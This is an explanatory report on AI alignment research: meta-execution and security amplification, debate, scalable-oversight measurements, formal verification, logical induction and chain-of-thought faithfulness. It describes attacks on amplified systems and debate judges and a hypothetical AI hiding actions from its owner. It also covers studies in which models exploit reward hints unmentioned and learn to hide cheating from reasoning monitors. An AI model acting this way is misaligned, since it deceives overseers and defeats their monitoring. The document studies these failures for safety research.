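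People can test some of this by standing in for the copies. Christiano proposed checking whether people judge arguments at least as well by abstract methods as by reading them directly. He also proposed choosing a simple idea and seeing whether a group could make decisions without any member encountering it, even when an adversary wrote the input. He spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic, but still considered it an open question whether the method could work at all.

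### What dividing questions requires

Christiano later added a note to the 2016 proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own. He didn't explain why in the note. *Universality and security amplification* sets conditions for the scheme that suggest some likely reasons, although Christiano doesn't present them as an explanation of the note. He remains optimistic about security amplification itself.

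The argument depends on simple questions being safe. Let k₁ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one agent, and k₀ the complexity below which the group can't divide questions further. If k₀ is less than k₁, the group can divide any question complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one agent. Building a group out of such groups raises the required complexity again.

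To define complexity, Christiano imagines a person making up a question at random, using any of many methods that aren't actively evil. If µ(Q) is the chance of producing question Q, then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, the person takes a random question and picks one of the sub-questions that arise in answering it. Sub-questions that arise in many places therefore count as simple. "When did X happen?" might come up in asking whether X helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If each question has N sub-questions, and the Qᵢ are all the questions that lead to sub-question Q′, then

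µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

Suppose N is 16, and a thousand questions, each with a chance of one in a trillion, lead to the same sub-question. The sub-question's chance is then more than 1,000/32, or about 31, in a trillion, so it is about five bits simpler than the questions that led to it. If only ten questions lead to it, the formula doesn't guarantee that it is simpler. A useful sub-question therefore has to leave out enough detail that nobody could easily guess the original question from it. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition of complexity but expected that researchers could find a better one.

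Christiano thought people could test whether simple questions were safe. Someone generating a question every thirty seconds full-time would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people about two million. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so a test equivalent to 100 million (10⁸) random questions seemed easy. He felt fairly safe assuming that this many random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

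Those figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. If the simplest attack has a complexity somewhere between them, the group has to keep dividing questions until every piece is simpler than that attack. Since the group doesn't know the attack's exact complexity, it would have to do all its thinking in pieces of about 27 bits to be confident of its safety. Meta-execution doesn't guarantee that useful thinking can be divided into pieces that small.

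Safe pieces could also add up to an unsafe whole, as Yudkowsky argued about groups of aligned agents. Christiano described how some patterns of behaviour may spread through the group because they are good at spreading, and may become powerful in pursuing aims that nobody chose. He thought that applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups could probably deal with this.

The group may also set up harmful optimisation by accident. Suppose one copy asks "What does the owner want?" and the answer lists early deliveries, low fuel costs and happy shops. Another then asks "What behaviour is best according to this list?" The best-scoring plan might involve hiding a change of route from the owner, because an objection could delay the bread. Both questions sound innocent, and Christiano didn't think sensible copies would be enough to prevent this. They would have to know which kinds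 of optimisation are harmful, a question his reply to Yudkowsky also left open.

In a later discussion he preferred the question "Given that this is my best guess about what the owner wants, what should I do?" It leaves room to find out more or ask the owner. But knowing a safe wording for one question doesn't enable the copies to recognise the next dangerous one.

### Attacks on the system instead of its members

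A critic argued in 2018 that meta-execution can run any program, because the copies can operate a Turing machine like the people in Yudkowsky's example, with labels standing for the tape and the current position. The critic thought any system useful for answering general questions would probably have this ability, because many kinds of systems acquire it very easily. An attacker might then find an input that makes the system run a program hidden in that input, without corrupting any of the copies. The critic compared this to software attacks in which an intruder can't add code but can chain together pieces of existing code.

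A system that can run any program doesn't have to run every program it receives. A clerk with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any calculation, but wouldn't start one just because a customer's letter contained instructions. The copies can be sceptical of their input in the same way, and Christiano counted on them to be.

But whether an input looks suspicious often depends on context. The critic also credited William Saunders, another participant in these discussions, with the point that developers might accept the system's ability to run any program and hope that harmful inputs would be hard to find. Copies that see very little of the input would then be less able to notice and avoid those inputs. The scheme could therefore make the whole system less secure even if it made each member more secure.

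Suppose someone sends the bakery a long message asking which customers have paused their orders for August and, twenty paragraphs later, asking for a list of delivery addresses. Each request might have an ordinary explanation, but a burglar could use the two answers together to find empty houses. If different copies handle the two requests, neither has a reason to object.

The system could assign copies to compare different parts of the message, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Summaries would reduce the work, but the copy that writes a summary has to predict which details might matter in combination with parts of the message it wasn't given.

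### Knowledge that doesn't come apart

Dai's translation example challenges the assumption that useful tasks can be divided. A person who has learned French from long experience may translate a sentence well without knowing how they do it. They can use what they know only by reading the sentence.

Christiano proposed dividing such tasks anyway and accepting worse results. No translator would see the whole sentence, and after enough rounds the agent might not know any French and only be able to recommend consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common questions.

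Christiano hoped that a large enough group of these overseers could still become arbitrarily capable by learning from the outside world, including from people who speak French. The simple questions would then form a core for reasoning. In principle, developers could store human answers to all of them in a giant table, and a system that used the table enough times could produce sophisticated behaviour. Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, it was about equally likely to use an explicit core that researchers understood or a messy one learned from humans. He also thought finding an explicit core was the most likely way for MIRI-style research to add value.

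Dai replied that corrigibility might depend on the same kind of knowledge as translation. To help someone while leaving them in control, a person has to understand an ambiguous request, work out what the other person cares about and balance several considerations. People can't explain most of how they do this. If meta-execution gives each copy only a small piece, the overseer may take requests too literally and not realise it has misunderstood.

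The system could ask outside people for help, but Dai saw the same dilemma there. An attack in a large piece of a problem may corrupt them, yet if they see only small pieces, they may be unable to use the knowledge the system needs. He concluded that corrigibility couldn't be learned safely, at least not in any way clear to him.

Christiano answered that he required less of a corrigible agent than Dai had assumed. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make money, and it secretly hacks a bank without knowing that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which he expected developers to be able to avoid. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI kept the hack secret to prevent the user from correcting it. The core had to avoid failures of corrigibility from the start, but it could get better at understanding people as amplification continued.

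Dai then said he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his own best guess about how amplification could work. The narrower definition makes the translation problem less damaging, because an agent can avoid deceiving its user without understanding every request. But the agent still has to recognise when it is deceiving someone or reducing their control. Dai's objection applies again if people recognise this through knowledge they can't divide into small questions.

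Another participant replied that the overseer needn't work out such things alone in fifteen minutes. AI researchers could spend a long time preparing instructions that would help it and its assistants notice ambiguities. Dai asked why, in that case, they shouldn't write those instructions as a computer program. Christiano thought that even people who saw only small inputs could express much more than hand-written code could. But he thought it mattered more that amplification could turn an extremely slow program into one fast enough to compete.

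### Debate, oversight and reasoning time

A commenter who later searched the forum LessWrong found only one passing reference in three years to either security amplification or meta-execution. Researchers have continued to work on the underlying problem of building a judge that a more capable system can't easily fool.

In one approach, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The debaters can divide a large claim into smaller claims and continue the argument over one of those. A dishonest debater can exploit this by dividing a false claim into so many plausible smaller claims that the honest debater can't find the false one with any reasonable amount of computation.

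Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this problem. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then challenges the estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on a smaller claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't need to find the flaw in the argument.

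Suppose an argument holds only if all hundred of its steps are true. One step is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can give each step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has a probability of about 37%, and the prover doesn't know which estimate to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, under certain stability assumptions. Roughly, very small changes in the probabilities of the steps mustn't change the conclusion.

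The hundred-step argument doesn't meet that condition. Even if every step is true, estimating each one at 99% reduces the probability of the conclusion to 37%, and an honest prover may be unable to show that any one estimate is a percentage point too low. The protocol protects the judge from some misleading arguments, but it may also reject sound arguments with long chains of reasoning. How useful the theorem is in practice depends on how many important arguments are stable.

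In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger system grows. They treated oversight as a game between the two and gave each player an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. They measured language models in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a game about hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They then used the results to estimate how well a chain of models could work, in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one that becomes the next overseer.

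| Game | Estimated success with a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

With a 400-point gap, the weaker player in an ordinary Elo contest would score about 9%. The estimated success rates of oversight fell further for stronger systems. Even in debate, oversight failed almost half the time, which is far from the security that an extensive search would require. If the strong system could make five independent attempts, it would get past the overseer at least once in about 96% of cases. However, the estimates depend on four artificial games, and a better method of oversight might succeed more often with the same models.

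Giving one model more time to think is closer to Christiano's original picture of a policy that thinks for one second and another that thinks for a day. In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, and didn't train the models specifically to resist the attacks. In many tests, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models used more computation to reason.

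However, more reasoning didn't reliably help when the rules about what the model should refuse were ambiguous, since an attacker could look for a case that the rules seemed to allow. The researchers also studied attacks on the reasoning itself, such as getting a model to think for less time. Overall, the results support the idea that a slower version of a model can be harder to attack. The experiments didn't test whether the gain survives distillation into a fast model, or whether further rounds would keep multiplying it.

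Later in 2025, Tong Wu and colleagues found similar benefits in smaller open models, but only while the attacker couldn't see the intermediate reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, because a model has more chances to write something harmful before it reaches a safe answer. In meta-execution, the copies' messages to one another are also intermediate reasoning, so a system with many more copies would also have to hide those messages from an attacker.

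## Adding logic-style reasoning to a learned agent

In 2017, Christiano found it hard to name a logic technique worth adding to ALBA, other than "run your agent for a while", which ALBA could already do.

This is difficult partly because "logic" covers several kinds of reasoning. An agent can write formal proofs, estimate how likely an unproved mathematical claim is to be true, or think about a question for a long time in ordinary language. People can check a formal proof even if they distrust its author, but they have no comparable way to check an estimate or a long train of thought.

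### A small checker for an untrusted prover

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact language. Each statement must be an axiom or a premise, or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker rejects the list if any statement fails this test. The prover could be a language model that guesses, or one that is trying to deceive its users, because the checker rejects invalid steps regardless of how the prover found them. Only the checker has to be trustworthy, and it can be a small program.

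AlphaProof is built on this division of labour. According to Google DeepMind (2024), it combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning algorithm and writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker. It therefore has the exact evaluator that the bakery's planner lacked on School Lane, since a correct checker will reject a bad proof however long the system searches. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the system trained on 80 million statements that software had translated into formal language. A bad translation does little harm at that stage, because the system still gets practice from proving the wrong statement.

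At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry system solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

The proofs have since become much larger. In early 2026, a start-up's AI agent formally verified Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning proofs about packing spheres in higher dimensions, according to Live Science's *AI just verified a proof*. Then, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when ARC's post about λ appeared. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts it at roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

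The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. Lean checks proofs with a small part called the kernel. Lean has had bugs, so the communities also ran checkers that others had written in different programming languages. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers have their own formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

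A program with no mathematical skill can therefore check an argument that no person could read in full. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### When an opaque part can be trusted

Christiano had used the toaster, the SAT solver and the relativity textbook to argue that people reasonably rely on things they can't fully explain. Dai answered the toaster and textbook examples, as well as the solver, in the thread under *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*. Dai argued that an ideal reasoner shouldn't let food affect its conclusions, and that it should be easy to show that the toaster doesn't affect them. Dai also said that a reader may be able to check directly that a textbook contains nothing manipulative.

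Dai called a complex object "opaque" if nobody had designed it to be easy to reason about. An ordinary microprocessor is opaque because it may contain flaws or backdoors that are hard to detect, while one designed to be provably correct is transparent, even if it is just as complicated.

Christiano then used himself as the example instead of an ideal reasoner. He was happy to trust his own future reasoning, even though he would use opaque toasters and textbooks and new memories would change his conclusions. Dai replied that this trust comes from experience. He said people have fairly strong evidence that reading another human's textbook won't derail their thinking beyond recovery, and that any small effect is lost in the ordinary noise of human thought.

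Dai didn't think such evidence would be enough for an AI surrounded by other superintelligent AIs. A subtle mistake in a textbook may be harmless as long as nobody nearby can exploit the errors it causes. The toaster's owner was also more capable than the engineer and watched the whole job, and the user of a large neural network has neither advantage.

Formal proof is safer than Christiano's examples because the user can check everything that matters about the output. A hostile SAT solver could choose the most harmful of thousands of legal delivery routes, but a hostile prover gains much less by choosing among proofs of one theorem, because they all establish the same thing. The prover could still hide malicious code in the files, which is why the people checking the Riemann proof worked from an export that couldn't run code.

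The choice matters again if the AI supplies a plan along with its proof. Steve Omohundro, a researcher who advocates provably safe systems, recommends this in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. An untrusted AI would produce designs, programs or control actions, each with a proof that it meets stated goals, and a trusted system would check the proof, using little computation, before anyone used the result. If many designs meet the goals, the AI still decides which one people get.

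### What the formal statement leaves out

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose the bakery wants a proof that the planner never sends the van out with too little fuel. A programmer writes the requirement as

fuel in tank − fuel needed ≥ 0

and declares both quantities to be natural numbers, that is, 0, 1, 2 and so on. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because the result has to be a natural number too. If the tank holds 20 litres and the route needs 25, Lean computes

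20 − 25 = 0

and 0 ≥ 0 is true. The requirement is therefore true of every possible route, and a prover can establish it in one line. The checker is right to accept the proof, and the van runs out of fuel. The programmer should have written

fuel needed ≤ fuel in tank

which is false for this route.

A better prover or a second checker wouldn't have helped. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple argues that a trusted kernel is much harder to "reward hack" than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This advantage depends on the requirement being right. If it is wrong, a prover rewarded for accepted proofs can earn its reward with the one-line proof.

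The people checking the Riemann proof dealt with this problem too. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* reports that they used two independent comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's statement matched Mathlib's standard definition. It helped that Mathlib already had a definition, which the proof's author couldn't adjust to suit the proof, whereas a bakery that writes its own requirements has nothing to compare them with.

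A formal proof can also differ from its written explanation. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous question in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may well be correct, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why the checked proof works could be studying a different argument.

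The same gap can exist between components. If time is in minutes in the route planner's proof and in hours in the timetable's, both proofs can be valid while the combined system is wrong. Assume-guarantee reasoning catches this only if someone states what the numbers mean.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Delivery vans and people are harder to describe formally than a mathematical statement like the Riemann hypothesis. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of designs for systems that act in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

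The proposal doesn't depend on how developers built the AI or on anyone being able to interpret it. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on the other components for safety, much as Dai had suggested, whereas Christiano wanted the learned part itself to be benign or corrigible.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A learned black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law rank higher still. Safety specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people might want. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

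The specification must also be one that a system can satisfy completely. If the score has no upper limit, the search can keep favoring stranger plans that score higher. Once a plan meets a bounded requirement, searching further brings no benefit.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of things a person might do and requiring the verifier to confirm that the AI is safe for all of them. If the set for School Lane includes every movement a child could make, the verifier might approve only plans that avoid the street. With a smaller set, someone has to justify what it leaves out.

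Critics have mostly attacked the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the program wouldn't fail from certain internal bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even a perfect program would leave about 80% of the risk.

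Dickson thinks biological threats are even further out of reach. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. One commenter objected that nobody needs to simulate a whole body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That is a good answer for known dangers, but it doesn't cover new ones.

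Dickson also describes the proposal as an attempt to guarantee failure rates of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker guarantees, including bounds that allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that someone has proved safe in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and each step is one minute of driving. Over an eight-hour day, the bound is about 95%. Over 250 such days, it falls to about 0.0006%. The van might still drive safely all year, but the guarantee would give the owner almost no assurance of that.

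Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the three-part design only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

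They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This seems less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only the parts of the world that one plan depends on, while a verifier has to allow for every way that harm could occur. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that even with accurate predictions, errors in memory, evaluation or execution can lead to unsafe decisions.

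The specification has a similar problem even when software interacts only with other software. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program that sends a series of normal requests to an old database server on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. A proof could show that the program behaves as its author intended, but to show that it harms nothing else, the author would need to describe all the ways that other systems can break.

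*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system will fail to certify some safe cases, because they contain more information than the system can describe. This limit matters less if developers can choose what to build. Omohundro responds to such results by arguing that people should design systems to be easy to verify, and that a verifier that rejects some safe designs is only overcautious.

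Another option is to turn part of the learned system into ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes software that analyzed a neural network trained to add numbers, generated a Python program that did the same thing, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. The program replaces the opaque network, though Tegmark calls this a toy example. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can also apply to only some modules of a system, which leaves less of the system to control by other means.

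### What became of Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), would have been the largest test of these ideas described in the report's sources.

ARIA set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

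In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research because Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped the next phase of its work on physical applications and moved towards cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

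Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now builds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software. In September 2026, a funding call opened for teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack those components.

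Cybersecurity suits formal proof better than most physical tasks, because a program's behaviour is much easier to state exactly than a person's. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But a verified operating system doesn't make the AI that runs on it benign. ARIA's programme stopped before testing the original three-part design at scale, so its change of plan is little evidence about whether that design could have worked.

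Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. She also accepts that how much AI agents can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. An agent that helps write the specification can introduce flaws that checking the proof will not reveal.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

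An agent often has to act before anyone can prove the relevant claim. Ordinary probability theory is of limited help because it assumes a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time.

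"Logical Induction" compares the reasoner to a market. Each statement φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the price on day n is 50 cents, the reasoner gives φ a probability of 50% and will buy or sell at that price. A separate process keeps proving statements.

Let Tᵢ be a trader's purchases and sales on day i, and let Dₙ be the statements proved by day n. A world W labels every statement true or false, and PC(Dₙ) is the set of worlds that agree with Dₙ and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is what the trader's cash and shares would be worth in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

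{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W ∈ PC(Dₙ)}

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks only a finite amount and can gain without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

Suppose the market keeps charging 5 cents a share for claims that some distant digit of π is 7, and one in ten of these claims turns out to be true. A trader who buys a share each time gains an average of 5 cents per share. The trader could grow richer without limit by keeping the bets small and waiting for earlier ones to settle. To satisfy the criterion, the market must eventually charge about 10 cents, even for digits nobody has computed yet.

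The definition also covers statements that nobody can prove or disprove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would estimate whether a statement is provable, not whether it is true. The definition avoids this by counting a trader's wealth in every consistent world. If P costs 40 cents and "not P" costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents, and the pair is worth $1 in every such world. If prices stayed there, the trader could gain 10 cents again and again.

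The criterion also makes the probabilities converge and become consistent in the limit, so if φ implies ψ, φ ends up no more probable than ψ. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that a logical inductor outpaces the process that supplies its proofs and comes to trust its own reasoning.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It considers a growing list of possible traders and searches each day for prices at which their combined trades can't gain much. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run. Someone could replace the prices for the first billion days with nonsense, and the market would still satisfy the criterion.

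This makes it hard to use a logical inductor as a safe component. A planner searching for a plan that the inductor rates as almost certainly safe may find one whose safety the inductor currently overrates, much as the bakery's search found School Lane. The criterion allows a single disastrous mistake, because one mistake gives no trader an unlimited profit. A trader that had predicted well for years could also spend its winnings on distorting one important price. The criterion limits how long the trader can do this, but not how much harm one wrong price can cause.

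### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal theory T, that its action is safe. It plans to build a faster successor that follows the same rule in T. Before handing over control, it tries to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

Write □φ for "T proves φ". The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, so the first agent needs to get from "T proves it" to "it is true":

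□φ → φ

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The first agent can therefore vouch for the successor's conclusions in this way only when it can prove those conclusions itself. But the successor was built to reach conclusions that the first agent hadn't reached. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. If we add "not φ" to T as an axiom, the enlarged theory can prove that T doesn't prove φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent, so T already proves φ.

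A partial remedy is to give the first agent a stronger theory, T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses T. That successor can approve only agents that use a weaker theory than T, and so on. An agent that starts with ten layers of such axioms can approve only ten generations of successors. Researchers have found constructions that avoid this weakening, but some of them allow every agent to leave a task to its successor, so that nobody ever does it. The order desk and the planner failed in a similar way when each waited for the other.

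Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. This trust develops over time and concerns probabilities rather than proofs, so it avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem. The guarantee has the same weakness as the others, since it gives no day by which the trust will be justified.

People accept Lean's proofs without requiring a proof within Lean that its whole logic is sound. Löb's theorem implies that no such proof exists if the logic is consistent. A formal proof that a checker never accepts an error must therefore either assume something stronger than the logic it checks or cover only part of that logic. This is a good reason to use several checkers, but not a good reason to stop using proofs. The obstacle is serious for an agent that requires proof before every hand-off. Christiano's trust in his own future reasoning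 didn't depend on such proof, and neither does developers' trust in a trained successor they have tested.

### Thinking for longer

Dai saw two ways people might come to trust the result of running an agent for a while. In one, which he called white-box understanding, researchers would define good reasoning, explain why the definition is right and show that an algorithm approximates it. In the other, black-box understanding, they would define ideal reasoning by its results, imagining the answers a group of people would give after considering a question in a perfectly safe and supportive environment. They would then show that a practical method such as meta-execution gives a distribution of answers similar to the group's.

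Dai doubted that anyone could show this for a practical method in time. Researchers can't observe where ideal deliberation would lead on a philosophical question, so they have nothing to compare the method with. Even if the method's answers matched those of ideal deliberation in many tests, they could differ in rare cases. The imagined group might adopt fixed procedures that would be easier to copy, but it would probably keep the right to change them.

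He also expected meta-execution to have the same trouble with deliberation as with translation, because hearing an argument changes a person in ways they can't fully put into words. If he is right, good behaviour in ten-minute sessions is weak evidence about what a year of such sessions would lead to.

Christiano replied that an aligned AI has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, but it doesn't have to reach the conclusions they would reach after ideal reflection. He therefore hoped to show only that deliberation could make an agent smarter without introducing "bad" optimisation, which he tentatively equated with incorrigible optimisation.

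Dai asked how anyone would formalise that or establish it for a process with an opaque learned part. He also thought an AI that couldn't work out what its user would want on reflection was incompetent in at least one important way, and probably in others. Christiano answered that people can test competence by experiment. He agreed that the absence of bad optimisation was hard to define, but thought it looked easier than showing that a process reasons correctly, and might even be part of showing that.

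Christiano's standard is less demanding. A bakery assistant that can't settle a moral question can still tell the owner so and leave the decision open. But the standard, like his reply to Yudkowsky about groups of agents, depends on an exact definition of bad optimisation, which nobody has given. Long deliberation also gives such optimisation more time to develop.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

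Developers now train language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. An overseer could read this reasoning to look for bad optimisation, but it is evidence about the model's aims only if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A proof, by contrast, is valid however the prover found it.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

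They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. An overseer who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the cheating. But the hints were simple enough to use without writing anything down, so the results may not apply to harmful plans that need many written steps.

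Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in the same year that when a model sometimes cheated on programming tasks, a second model caught far more of the cheating if it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers penalised the first model for writing about cheating, it learned under heavy training to keep cheating without revealing its intention. The researchers had turned the overseer's evidence into something for training to optimise, as the bakery's makers did when they scored the travel-time model on trips that its own estimates had selected.

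OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning therefore have to measure monitorability again for each new model. They don't have to retest a proof checker when they switch to a better prover, although someone still has to read the statement that the prover proved.
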